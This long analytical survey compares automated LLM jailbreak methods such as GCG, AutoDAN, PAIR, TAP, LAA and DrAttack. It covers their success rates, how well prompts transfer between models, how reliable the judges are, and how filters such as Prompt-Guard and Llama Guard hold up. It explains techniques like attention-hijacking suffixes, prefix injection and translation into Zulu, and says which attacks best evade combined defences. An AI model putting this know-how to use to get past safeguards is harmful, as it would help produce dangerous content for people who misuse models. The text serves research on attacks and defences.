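| AutoDAN | Probability of an agreeing opening | Output probabilities for a chosen text | About 12 minutes on one graphics processor |
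| GPTFuzz | A judge's verdict | Answers only | On average 22 to 359 queries on hard requests, depending on the seeds |
| PAIR | A judge's verdict | Answers only | At most 90 queries |
| TAP | A judge's score and a check of the topic | Answers only | On average 12 to 116 queries, depending on the target |
| LAA | Probability of an agreeing first word | Output probabilities | Up to 10,000 steps per run |

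### Why the best candidate should beat the seed

There is a simple argument that a search should beat the prompt it started from. Let *p*₀ be the seed, *C* the set of all candidates, including the seed, and *s*(*p*) the score of a prompt *p*. If the search returns the candidate *p*\* with the highest score, then

*s*(*p*\*) ≥ *s*(*p*₀).

This is true by definition, however clumsy the search is. If every change makes the prompt worse, the search returns the seed.

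The argument applies to AutoDAN because the best prompts survive each round unchanged, to GPTFuzz because the seeds stay in the pool, and to LAA because it accepts only improvements. The published GCG algorithm lacks this safeguard because it always moves to the best new candidate, even if the current suffix was better. An attacker can easily fix this by saving the best suffix found so far. PAIR and TAP have no seed template, so the argument gives no basis for comparing them with one.

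A toy example with three templates and four requests illustrates the argument. Template A is the seed, and B and C are rewrites of it.

| Template | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Success rate | Average probability of an agreeing opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (seed) | Yes | Yes | No | No | 50% | 0.45 |
| B | No | No | No | Yes | 25% | 0.70 |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 75% | 0.60 |

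A search that scores templates by their success rate picks C and improves on the seed by 25 percentage points. Without C, it would keep A, and its success rate would not fall below the seed's. A search that chooses a template separately for each request can use C for the first three and B for the fourth, so it succeeds on all four. AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP and LAA all tailor at least part of the prompt to the request, which gives them an advantage over any fixed template.

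But a search that scores templates by the probability of an agreeing opening picks B. The score rises from 0.45 to 0.70, as the argument guarantees, but the success rate falls from 50% to 25%.

Luck could also explain C's 75%, because that rate comes from the same four requests the search used to choose C. Suppose that all three templates really succeed half the time, independently on each request. Each then has a 5/16 chance of succeeding on at least three of the four requests, and the chance that at least one template does so is 1 − (11/16)³, or about 68%. The winner would therefore usually score above the seed's true rate of 50% without being better on new requests.

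### When the score and the success rate diverge

An agreeing opening is a proxy for a harmful answer, but published results show that it can occur without one. When Liu and colleagues checked responses against a list of refusal phrases, GCG appeared to succeed on 97.1% of requests on Vicuna. The rate fell to 87.5% when they asked a language model whether the answers addressed the requests. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) observed in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* that some suffixes make a model agree to help and then refuse in the next sentence.

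The proxy can also reject prompts that work, because a model may comply by going straight to the first step, without the phrase that GCG targets. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the loss on Llama 3 after GCG had finished its search. The loss was still well above the range for the model's own ordinary answers, so GCG was pushing the model towards an opening that it would not naturally use.

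Noise in the score also weakens the guarantee. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, using settings that should have made the output constant, but the probabilities for the first word varied. A random search can therefore accept a change that only seemed to help.

Using a judge avoids the problem of the fixed opening but introduces the judge's mistakes. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and responses. Llama Guard, the judge they chose, counted 7% of the failures as successes and missed 47% of the real successes.

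A search that stops at the first positive verdict is especially prone to false positives. If each failed attempt had an independent 7% chance of being judged a success, the chance of at least one false success in 20 failures would be 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%. The real figure should be much lower, because the errors are not independent and judges rarely mistake a plain refusal for a success. Even so, false positives inflate the success rate of such a search more than that of a fixed template with only one attempt per request.

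GCG suffixes can apparently also help an attack in ways that GCG's loss does not measure. GCG optimizes a suffix to make the model begin its answer with an agreeing opening. Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote that opening into the answer themselves, so the suffix no longer had to produce it. Many GCG suffixes still raised the success rate above that of random suffixes.

### Why suffixes fit one request and one model

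To look for that effect, Ben-Tov and colleagues computed 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, each for a single request. They then tried the suffixes on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. GCG's loss on one request does not directly indicate which suffixes will work on many others.

The explanation seems to lie in the last few tokens before the answer. A chat model reads the user's message between special markers, and the final markers signal the start of the model's turn. Information from the message reaches these markers through attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier tokens. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to the final markers, almost all the successful attacks failed. When they copied the attention output at those markers from a successful attack into a failed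 one, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

They measured the suffix's influence as

*D* = ⟨*Y*ₛ, *Y*⟩ / ‖*Y*‖²,

where *Y* is the total attention output at the last marker in a given layer and *Y*ₛ is the part that comes from the suffix. The values for all the tokens add up to 1, so *D* works like a share. GCG suffixes had more than one and a half times the influence of other added texts, including a hand-written instruction to comply. The contribution of the harmful request itself almost disappeared.

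Suffixes with more influence also tended to work on more requests, but the correlation was only 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest, which leaves much of the difference between suffixes unexplained. Weakening the strongest attention links from the user's message to the markers cut GCG's success rate from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models, with little loss of ability. This is evidence that influence helps cause the jailbreaks, at least for GCG suffixes on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

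A suffix that works by overwhelming one model's attention may do little on another request or another model. Liu and colleagues tested this by reusing each prompt on the next 20 requests in their set. On Vicuna, GCG suffixes succeeded 30.6% of the time and AutoDAN's prompts 81.0%. The unmodified DAN prompt, which GCG had easily beaten on the requests its suffixes were optimized for, succeeded 34.2% of the time. When the prompts were optimized on Llama 2 and then used on Vicuna, GCG succeeded 13.7% of the time and AutoDAN 72.9%.

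A longer search can make a suffix transfer less well to other models. Zou and colleagues optimized a suffix on four open models and tested it on other models as the search ran. In the first half of the run, the loss fell and the transfer rate rose. In the second half, the loss continued to fall slightly, but the transfer rate fell too. This is overfitting, in which the search fits the suffix to peculiarities of the models it is optimized on, at the expense of features they share with other models.

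Readable prompts transfer between models better than GCG's meaningless strings, but they still often fail. Mehrotra and colleagues took prompts that had worked on Vicuna and tried them on GPT-4. None of 50 GCG prompts worked, compared with 7 of 49 from TAP and 8 of 47 from PAIR. When TAP's prompts came from GPT-4 Turbo instead, 24 of 42 worked on GPT-4, so the similarity of the two models also matters. No prompt from any of the three methods transferred to Llama 2. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that developers may have patched their models against GCG and that meaningless strings are less likely to transfer anyway.

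Yang and colleagues argue that GCG's objective causes much of the problem. Many prompts can jailbreak a given model, and some of these also work on other models. By insisting on an exact opening, GCG limits its search to a small region that may contain few of the shared prompts. They divide the loss into three parts:

*L* = *L*(start) + *L*(tail) + *L*(pattern).

*L*(start) covers the first few tokens of a complying answer, which decide whether the model complies. *L*(tail) covers the later tokens of the opening, where models differ in harmless details such as line breaks. *L*(pattern) is the extra loss because the model would comply in different words than the attacker chose.

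Their method removes the last two parts. The prompt tells the model how to begin, and the score counts only the first necessary tokens. With Llama 3 as the source, the average success rate on seven other models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%, and the rate on Llama 3 itself rose from 31.5% to 85.2%. The narrow objective had therefore also made the search miss prompts that worked on the source model.

Nearly all of the improvement in transfer came from the explicit instruction. Removing only *L*(pattern) gave an average of 44.8%, while removing only *L*(tail) gave 14.1%, lower than plain GCG. The best fix for the computed suffix was therefore to add prefix injection, an old technique from hand-written prompts that tells a model how to begin its answer.

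The average also hides large differences between models. The rate rose from 17.8% to 88.2% on Vicuna, but only from 5.8% to 13.5% on GPT-4. Better objectives have not made transfer reliable on well-defended models, even those from 2023 and 2024.

### More samples and different starting points

If a search tends to overfit, an attacker can instead generate many varied prompts and see which work. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* with a method called LIAR. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, writes *N* short continuations of the harmful request, and the attacker tries them all. The method involves no training or step-by-step improvement.

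They prove a bound on how far this procedure falls short of an ideal prompter, a source that produces the best possible suffixes. If *ρ*₀ is the distribution of suffixes from GPT-2 and *ρ*\* the distribution from the ideal prompter, a measure of the gap is at most

KL(*ρ*\* ‖ *ρ*₀) / (*N* − 1).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two distributions differ. It is constant for a given model and request, so the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of samples.

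The formula does not bound the shortfall in the success rate. Suppose only one in a million of GPT-2's suffixes works and the ideal prompter always picks it. The divergence is then ln(1,000,000), about 13.8. With 101 samples the bound is only 0.14, but the chance of finding the suffix in 101 tries is about one in 10,000. Sampling works well only if the generator produces successful prompts reasonably often.

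In tests on six models, LIAR succeeded on 32.7% of requests with one try, 60.0% with 10 and 79.5% with 100. If every request had been equally easy, at least one of ten independent tries would have succeeded about 98% of the time. The actual 60.0% means that some requests fail with nearly everything GPT-2 writes. GCG reached 86.4% with a single finished suffix per request, but computing each suffix took about 15 minutes, while LIAR needed less than a tenth of a second per try. Which method looks better depends on whether a study limits the number of tries or the computing time.

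A better generator can make sampling more effective. In *SALSA*, Rajput and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 1,686 GCG suffixes released by Ben-Tov and colleagues, then used it to generate new ones. A request counted as a success if any sampled suffix worked. By this measure, the new suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 Turbo with 99% success and to GPT-4o with 45%. The GPT-4o rate was more than twice that of the best rival with the same number of samples. The result suggests that GCG suffixes have common features that transfer better than most individual suffixes.

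The starting point can matter more than the number of samples or the quality of the search. On R2D2, for example, an open model trained to resist GCG, the rule-based template of Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded on 8% of requests, and adding a searched suffix raised the rate only to 12%. They then wrote a different template, which includes an example of harmful behaviour for the model to imitate. It succeeded on 90% of requests without search and 100% with it.

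The argument from the best candidate still holds here, since 12% is more than 8%. But it compares a prompt only with other candidates in the same search, and the search never included the better template. Similarly, on GPT-4o the standard template failed completely and search helped little, but a template that the researchers had adapted by hand, guided by the model's output probabilities, succeeded on 72% of requests before any suffix search.

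Search can also be used to find better role-play prompts. *Evading LLMs' Safety Boundary with Adaptive Role-Play Jailbreaking* (2025) presents RoleBreaker, which uses a model's internal activations and an adaptive search to improve the role in the prompt. The paper reports an average success rate of 87.3% with 4.0 attempts on seven open models. The researchers then applied what they had learned to three commercial models whose internals they could not see, GPT-4.1, GLM-4 and Gemini 2.0, and reached 84.3% with 4.3 attempts. Like the evolved personas of Zhang and colleagues, RoleBreaker's prompts are both optimized and role-play prompts.

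## The study that ranked optimized prompts first

Teams that introduce a search method usually test it on requests they chose themselves, with their own judge and a few rival methods. To compare methods under the same conditions, Chu and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany tested 13 of them on six models. They reported in February 2024 that optimized prompts "consistently achieve the highest attack success rates". That December they extended the study to 17 methods, eight models and eight defences. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the version published at ACL, a major conference on language technology, added a ninth model.

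The study's data only partly support its 2024 headline, which ranked optimized prompts first. A role-play template had the highest score on four of the six models but failed badly on another, while the search methods did reasonably well on all six. By 2025 the team had dropped the headline and was stressing how easily filters catch prompts built on known jailbreaks.

### Questions and attacks

The team merged the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft into one list of forbidden uses and wrote or collected ten questions for each of 16 categories. They left out a 17th category, child endangerment, after OpenAI warned them that it logs and reports such requests whatever their purpose. Some questions came from earlier test sets and others from a language model, and two people checked that each one broke the relevant rule. The team used the same number of questions per category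 to avoid the uneven coverage of AdvBench, the test set that Zou and colleagues released with GCG. AdvBench contains 24 requests about bombs, and in a sample of 100 of its requests, 27 fell under illegal activities and only one under political activities.

Equal numbers also give mild categories as much weight as dangerous ones. The baseline, averaged over the nine models of 2025, was 0.03 for illegal activities and 0.94 for questions about hiding the use of AI. Six categories had baselines of 0.78 or more: unlicensed professional advice, decisions that affect people's well-being, adult content, political activities, impersonation and undisclosed AI use. Chu and colleagues suggest that the people who rated answers during safety training paid less attention to these topics, or that developers accepted some violations to keep their models useful.

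Jailbreaks raised the average success rate in the ten stricter categories from 0.15 for plain questions to 0.46, but lowered it in the six milder ones from 0.85 to about two thirds. A method's overall score therefore depends partly on whether it spoils answers the model would have given anyway.

The 13 original methods include three hand-written templates, which had the most votes on a website for sharing jailbreaks. One is AIM, which tells the model to play an amoral character from a story about Machiavelli. The other two use a fictional "developer mode". Three more methods disguise the question: Base64, translation into Zulu, and a combination of Base64, prefix injection and style rules that Wei and colleagues had tested.

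AutoDAN, GPTFuzz, GCG, PAIR and TAP all search for a prompt. Masterkey only rewords an existing jailbreak. Its code was not available, so the team had GPT-4 reword AIM. The last method, Generation Exploitation, asks the plain question without a jailbreak prompt, under 50 different settings for how the model picks its words.

The other four methods came out after the first version of the study. LAA combines a long template with a short random search. Like GCG, COLD uses gradients to find suffixes, but it searches a continuous space of token scores before turning the result into text. AdvPrompter trains a small model to write suffixes. DrAttack splits a question into fragments and replaces words with harmless-looking synonyms. The team classes DrAttack as obfuscation, though it also revises its prompts over several rounds.

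### Fifty steps and one judge

A step means different things in different methods, so the team defined it as one modification of a prompt and allowed at most 50 per question. PAIR, for example, ran ten conversations of five rounds each. GCG and COLD change the prompt only slightly at each step, so the team allowed them 500 of their own steps.

The 50-step limit affects some methods more than others. Andriushchenko and colleagues had allowed LAA up to 10,000 steps per run. If LAA still does well with 50, its success probably comes more from its template and starting suffix than from its search.

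The fixed templates had no steps to use, so they got one attempt per question. Generation Exploitation got 50 answers per question and needed only one of them to succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing results measured in such different ways.

GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, which had to meet all three criteria described earlier. It agreed with the majority vote of three people on all but 33 of the 640 responses (94.84%), and the three agreed well among themselves. On the same responses, a search for stock phrases matched the vote 75.63% of the time, and a judging model that gave only one overall label matched it 67.03% of the time. Single-label judges often counted an answer as harmful when it only rephrased the forbidden request.

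Using one judge for every method also reduces a common bias. Many searches stop when their own judge marks an attempt as successful, and their inventors then use the same judge to compare them with rivals. Prompts that exploit that judge's mistakes would look more successful than they are. The search and final judges were not fully separate here, because PAIR and TAP used GPT-4 to score their attempts and a newer version of GPT-4 judged the final results. If the two versions made similar mistakes, PAIR and TAP would have benefited.

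Later evidence on the JailbreakRadar judge is less favourable. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested several judges on another set of human-labelled answers. The best matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, and the well-known StrongReject and HarmBench judges matched them 89.5% and 88.3% of the time. The JailbreakRadar judge did noticeably worse.

An error rate of 5% on 160 questions would mean eight wrong verdicts. If all eight erred in the same direction, they would shift a method's score by 0.05, which is more than the gap between several of the methods.

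### The 2024 headline and its own table

The next table gives the results for the six original models. The averages in the last column cover only the three open models, Vicuna, ChatGLM3 and Llama 2, because AutoDAN and GCG need access that the companies behind the other three do not provide.

| Method | Vicuna | ChatGLM3 | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | All six | Three open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
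| AIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| AutoDAN | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.58 | – | – | – | – | 0.82 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| TAP | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| PAIR | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| GCG | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.56 | – | – | – | – | 0.62 |
| Plain question | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

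AutoDAN has the highest average, 0.82, but only over the three open models. AIM averages 0.76 over all six models, ahead of TAP at 0.70, PAIR at 0.66 and GCG at 0.62, though GCG's average also covers only three models.

Comparing averages over different models can mislead, since a method may look better only because it wasn't tested on a difficult model. On the same three models, AutoDAN still averages 0.82 but AIM drops to 0.68, which widens AutoDAN's lead from 0.06 to 0.14. GPTFuzz is then level with AIM, and TAP (0.65) and GCG (0.62) are close behind.

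Almost all of AutoDAN's lead comes from Llama 2. AIM scores 0.01 higher on Vicuna and 0.03 higher on ChatGLM3. These gaps are too small to rank the two methods, but they show that AutoDAN's elaborate search gained nothing over AIM, a single popular template, on models that barely resisted AIM.

Among the 13 original methods, AIM came first on Vicuna, ChatGLM3, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. PAIR came first on GPT-4, with the Zulu translation a close second at 0.76. On Llama 2, Generation Exploitation came first at 0.72, and AutoDAN was the best of the methods that use a jailbreak prompt. So optimized prompts did not consistently achieve the highest rates, if "consistently" means on every model.

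The claim is better supported for worst cases. On Llama 2, AIM fell to 0.13, well below the baseline of 0.31, so an attacker would have done better to ask plainly. TAP never scored below 0.44, PAIR never below 0.48 and AutoDAN never below 0.58. An attacker who knew nothing about the target could rely on a search to work fairly often. AIM would usually do better but might fail almost completely.

The starting prompt also matters in this comparison. AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, the two searches that matched or beat AIM on the open models, are the ones that start from hand-written jailbreaks. AIM had a higher average than GCG, TAP or PAIR. The 2024 table therefore supports the claim that searching improves a hand-written prompt better than it supports the claim that searching from scratch beats one.

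Generation Exploitation matches AutoDAN's average of 0.82 on the three open models without changing a word of the question. It gets 50 attempts per question, so its score is hard to compare with the others. Still, the result suggests that repeated sampling could account for some of the success that studies credit to clever prompts.

### Newer models and a stronger search

For the later versions, the team added Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, two open models from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They lacked the computing power to run DeepSeek-V3 themselves, so they used its online service and could not apply the white-box methods to it.

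| Method | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Average over nine models | Average over five open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | 0.88 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| AutoDAN | 0.52 | 0.50 | – | – | 0.70 |
| TAP | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| GCG | 0.51 | 0.48 | – | – | 0.57 |
| PAIR | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| DrAttack | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| AIM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
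| Plain question | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The five open models in the last column are Vicuna, ChatGLM3 and the three versions of Llama. AIM scored 0.00 on both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, although these models answered 39% of the questions when the team asked them without a template. The AIM template itself must have triggered the refusals, since the models refused even the mild questions when it was added.

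Yet AIM succeeded on all 160 questions against DeepSeek-V3, the most recent model in the study. DeepSeek apparently had not trained its model to recognize even this well-known template. Across all applicable attacks, the average success rate against DeepSeek-V3 was 0.75, the highest of the nine models. Chu and colleagues take this as a sign that some developers do not make preventing jailbreaks a high priority.

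Despite these extremes, AIM's average over nine models is 0.62, close to TAP's 0.65 and PAIR's 0.64. AIM scored near that average only on GPT-4. On the five open models, it averaged 0.41, which is practically the baseline and lower than every search in the table. The 2025 results support the 2024 headline better than the original results do.

LAA has the highest average, 0.87. It scored highest or tied for highest on all nine models except GPT-4 and PaLM 2. The overall winner is a search method, but it depends on a detailed hand-written template and had only 50 steps to improve it. For each model, the team used the template and strategy that LAA's inventors had prepared for it, or the Llama 3 version if there was none. Some of LAA's advantage therefore comes from earlier human work on the same models.

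The results by category show how LAA's lead shrank on Llama 3.1. Averaging the ten stricter categories separately from the six milder ones gives these figures:

| Method on Llama 3.1 | Ten stricter categories | Six milder categories |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| GCG | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| LAA | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| PAIR | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| DrAttack | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| TAP | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Plain question | 0.11 | 0.85 |

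LAA has the highest overall score on Llama 3.1, at 0.55, but its lead comes entirely from questions the model mostly answers without a jailbreak. AutoDAN and GCG do slightly better in the stricter categories. LAA had averaged 0.80 in the same ten categories on Llama 3, so most of its effect on dangerous questions disappeared in the next version of the model.

Success rates differ widely even within the stricter group. On terrorist content, LAA succeeded on none of the questions with Llama 3.1, while translation into Zulu succeeded on 40% of them. Chu and colleagues suggest that certain English phrases trigger extra safeguards in the model. Translation removes those phrases, while LAA leaves the forbidden question in plain English. Because each category has only ten questions, this result is tentative evidence about the mechanism and doesn't firmly rank the methods.

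### Tests over seven months

From January to August 2024, the team also repeated the black-box attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. On 16 February, OpenAI began using the name "GPT-3.5" for a new version of the model, and every attack except PAIR became less successful. The hand-written templates and most of the disguises largely stopped working. GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP stayed fairly stable.

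AIM's score of 0.99 on GPT-3.5 in the main results therefore appears to come from the older version. The 2025 average combines it with results for models released months later. Using a score from after the update would have lowered AIM's average further.

The version of GPT-4 stayed the same throughout, and only Base64 and one of the developer-mode templates became slightly less successful. This fits the earlier finding by Shen and colleagues that templates can keep working for a long time on an unchanged model.

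### What happens when filters are switched on

Companies often place other programs around a chat model to check its inputs and outputs. The team tested eight such defences, first one at a time and then all together. One, Self-Reminder, adds an instruction to answer responsibly. The others look for suspicious prompts or harmful content.

A perplexity filter blocks text to which a small language model assigns very low probability. The team used GPT-2 and set the limit slightly above the highest perplexity among their plain questions. Erase-and-check deletes tokens from a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains, so that an added string cannot hide the request. Prompt-Guard is a small classifier that Meta trained on a large collection of attacks. The other four are OpenAI's moderation service and three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's larger model for detecting unsafe content.

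The next table shows each method's average success rate over all the models it could run on. It includes only the three individual defences with the most revealing differences.

| Method | Built on a known jailbreak? | No defence | Perplexity filter | Prompt-Guard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | Yes | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
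| AIM | Yes | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| GPTFuzz | Yes | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| DrAttack | No | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| TAP | No | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| COLD | No | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| PAIR | No | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| GCG | No | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Prompt-Guard alone reduced the score of LAA, which had ranked first, to zero. It also reduced the scores of AIM, AutoDAN, Masterkey and both developer-mode templates to zero, but it hardly affected TAP, PAIR or DrAttack. With all eight defences active, DrAttack scored highest at 0.36, followed by TAP, COLD and PAIR. An attack's score against an undefended model therefore poorly predicted its score against a defended one.

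The defences varied a lot in strength. OpenAI's moderation service lowered GPTFuzz's score by 0.08 and no other method's by more than 0.01. Self-Reminder never lowered a score by more than 0.09. Erase-and-check cut LAA's score to 0.06 and AutoDAN's to 0.01, but left DrAttack's at 0.58. The perplexity filter stopped most GCG suffixes and Zulu translations, to which GPT-2 assigns low probability, but had no effect on prompts in fluent English.

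The team also measured the bypass rate, the share of prompts that get past a defence whether or not the model then complies:

BR = *b* / *m*,

where *b* is the number of prompts that pass and *m* the total. With everything switched on, the bypass rate was 0.55 for DrAttack, 0.23 for TAP and 0.19 for PAIR. Comparing these figures with the success rates suggests that about four fifths of the TAP and PAIR prompts that got through also succeeded, and about two thirds of DrAttack's. The filters were doing most of the work, and the models themselves stopped relatively few of the prompts that passed.

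Some of those successes may come from mild questions that a model would answer anyway and a filter would have little reason to block. The team gives no success rate for plain questions with the defences in place, so it is unclear how much of TAP's 0.19 comes from mild questions. They also measured only attacks. A company considering all eight defences would need to know how often the combination blocks harmless requests, because each extra filter adds its own mistakes.

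The attacks were not designed to get past these defences, and the team describes no search that used the filters' output to improve its prompts. In principle, PAIR or TAP could treat a blocked prompt as another failure and revise it, and GPTFuzz could discard templates that a filter catches. The defended results therefore show how well existing methods get past filters they were not adapted to, and such attacks are easier to stop than adaptive ones.

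### Why prompts grown from seeds look alike

Chu and colleagues attribute the results to where the prompts come from. A search that starts from a widely shared template changes some words or adds a suffix but keeps most of the structure. The resulting prompts resemble one another and differ from ordinary requests, so a classifier can learn to recognize them as easily as it can the templates.

AIM prompts average about 383 tokens and the forbidden questions about 15, so roughly 96% of what the model receives is the template, which is the same each time. AutoDAN, GPTFuzz, LAA and Masterkey prompts also average more than 300 tokens. PAIR and TAP produce shorter prompts tailored to each question, which leaves less repeated text for a filter to detect.

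In its 2025 classification, the team calls AutoDAN, GPTFuzz and LAA "heuristic-based" because they use general search techniques to modify an existing jailbreak. It calls GCG, COLD, PAIR and TAP "feedback-based" because a gradient or a judge's score guides each change and they need no jailbreak to start from. The names are somewhat misleading, since AutoDAN and LAA also rely on a score from the target model. The two groups differ more clearly in whether they start from an existing jailbreak.

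One defence result strongly supports this explanation. Every method built on a known jailbreak scored 0.00 against the eight combined defences, while four of the methods without one scored 0.16 or more. Masterkey, which rewords AIM, adds further support because its scores were close to AIM's, at 0.95 on DeepSeek-V3 but only 0.07 on Llama 3 and 0.05 on Llama 3.1.

The explanation fits the models' own training less well. AutoDAN also starts from a role-play template, yet its score fell only from 0.58 on Llama 2 to 0.50 on Llama 3.1. LAA reached 0.88 on Llama 3, which rejected AIM every time. A model can evidently learn to refuse one family of templates without learning to refuse another. External filters caught both, perhaps because they only have to recognize an attack and not also write a useful answer.

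Prompt-Guard's training data also matters. If Meta included these well-known templates or similar ones, the classifier's perfect score against them shows that defenders can catch known jailbreaks, but not that a classifier could catch prompts developed from a new, private seed. A direct test would start AutoDAN or GPTFuzz from unpublished hand-written prompts.

Attacks that don't start from a hand-written seed can still be detected. GCG has no seed, but its suffixes are gibberish, and the combined defences reduced its score to 0.02. AdvPrompter, which trains a model to write readable suffixes, fell to 0.04 from an already low 0.34. The methods that held up best produced varied prompts in fairly natural language. DrAttack did this by disguising the question rather than inventing a story around it, which explains why it also evaded filters that look for dangerous phrases.

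Because of these findings, Chu and colleagues no longer ranked optimized prompts first in the December 2024 abstract. They emphasized instead that every model was vulnerable and that no defence stopped all attacks. In the 2025 abstract, they describe heuristic-based attacks as successful but "easy to mitigate by defenses, causing low practicality". They advise researchers to give such attacks lower priority and concentrate on methods that need no seed.

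That advice makes sense for companies that already use filters like Prompt-Guard. It is less useful for someone who runs an open model without filters, since LAA was still the strongest attack there. The advice also doesn't restore the earlier ranking of hand-written and optimized prompts. The team's main distinction now puts AIM and LAA in the same group, even though a person wrote AIM and a search helped produce LAA.

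### Running time, prompt length and transfer

Fixed templates take almost no time to prepare. For the other methods, the team measured how long each took to work through all 160 questions on a server with two high-end graphics processors. The figures are rough because several methods involve waiting for answers from online services. They exclude DeepSeek-V3, whose service was too unstable to time.

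| Method | Average time for 160 questions | Success rate when prompts from Vicuna are reused on eight other models |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | 338 minutes | 0.41 |
| DrAttack | 492 minutes | 0.45 |
| LAA | 513 minutes | 0.63 |
| COLD | 578 minutes | 0.32 |
| AutoDAN | 699 minutes | 0.55 |
| PAIR | 701 minutes | 0.40 |
| TAP | 772 minutes | 0.54 |
| AdvPrompter | 1,324 minutes | 0.35 |
| GCG | 2,162 minutes | 0.35 |

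GCG was the slowest, at about 13.5 minutes per question, compared with just over three for LAA and two for GPTFuzz. GCG's success rate was lower than AutoDAN's on all five open models, though by no more than 0.02 on the three Llama models. Most of AdvPrompter's time went to training. Once trained, it wrote prompts for all 160 questions in about 40 minutes, so an attacker with thousands of requests could spread the training time across them.

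Long prompts also cost more, since commercial services charge by the token. An AIM prompt uses about ten times as many input tokens as a question translated into Zulu, which averages 38 tokens. The difference is trivial for a single request but adds up in a large automated campaign. GCG and COLD add a short string of fixed length and produce the shortest prompts of the feedback-based methods, though GCG needs a lot of computation to find its string.

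In the transfer tests on eight other models, the plain questions averaged 0.40 with no jailbreak. GCG, COLD and AdvPrompter prompts scored lower than that, PAIR's scored no higher, and LAA, AutoDAN and TAP prompts scored 0.14 to 0.23 higher. Chu and colleagues suggest that prompts transfer through their meaning rather than their exact tokens, and that LAA benefits from a template that suits many models.

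LAA's transferred prompts scored 0.99 on GPT-3.5, where Andriushchenko and colleagues had found that the template worked without any search. The same prompts scored 0.21 on Llama 2, below the baseline of 0.31. All the transferred attacks together averaged 0.28 on each of the three Llama models, also below the baselines. Reusing prompts therefore worked best on models that were already easy to jailbreak.

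TAP was an exception in one of the strictest categories, terrorist content. Its prompts, transferred from Vicuna to GPT-4, succeeded on 60% of the questions in that category. The average for all nine transferred methods was only 7%, so the other eight almost never worked.

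## Other side-by-side tests, from 2024 to the models of 2026

Other comparisons only partly reproduce the 2024 ranking. On recent models, searches usually beat famous role-play templates such as AIM and DAN. But fixed prompts that disguise the request as a harmless task, such as finishing a piece of code, matched or beat searches in several tests. Results also depend on how many tries each method gets, and few studies give every method the same number.

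### HarmBench and its successors

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues released HarmBench in 2024 so that researchers could test attacks under standard conditions. Niloy and Rahaman (2026) report in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* that it covers 510 harmful behaviours, 18 attack methods and 33 target models and defences. HarmBench has its own judge, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to answer yes or no.

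Later teams have mostly reused parts of HarmBench. Some use its requests and others use its judge, but each team picks its own attacks and its own limit on tries. Two success rates "on HarmBench" can therefore come from quite different tests.

### Thirteen attacks on ten models

Xu and colleagues presented the broadest of these tests at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. They ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using 200 HarmBench requests. GPT-4o scored the answers, Llama Guard scored them again, and people settled disagreements. The researchers kept each attack's settings from its original paper and limited conversations to 20 turns.

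The 13 attacks don't include GCG or a fixed role-play template, and the results have no baseline for plain requests. The test therefore can't directly repeat the 2024 comparison, but it can compare searches with other fixed methods.

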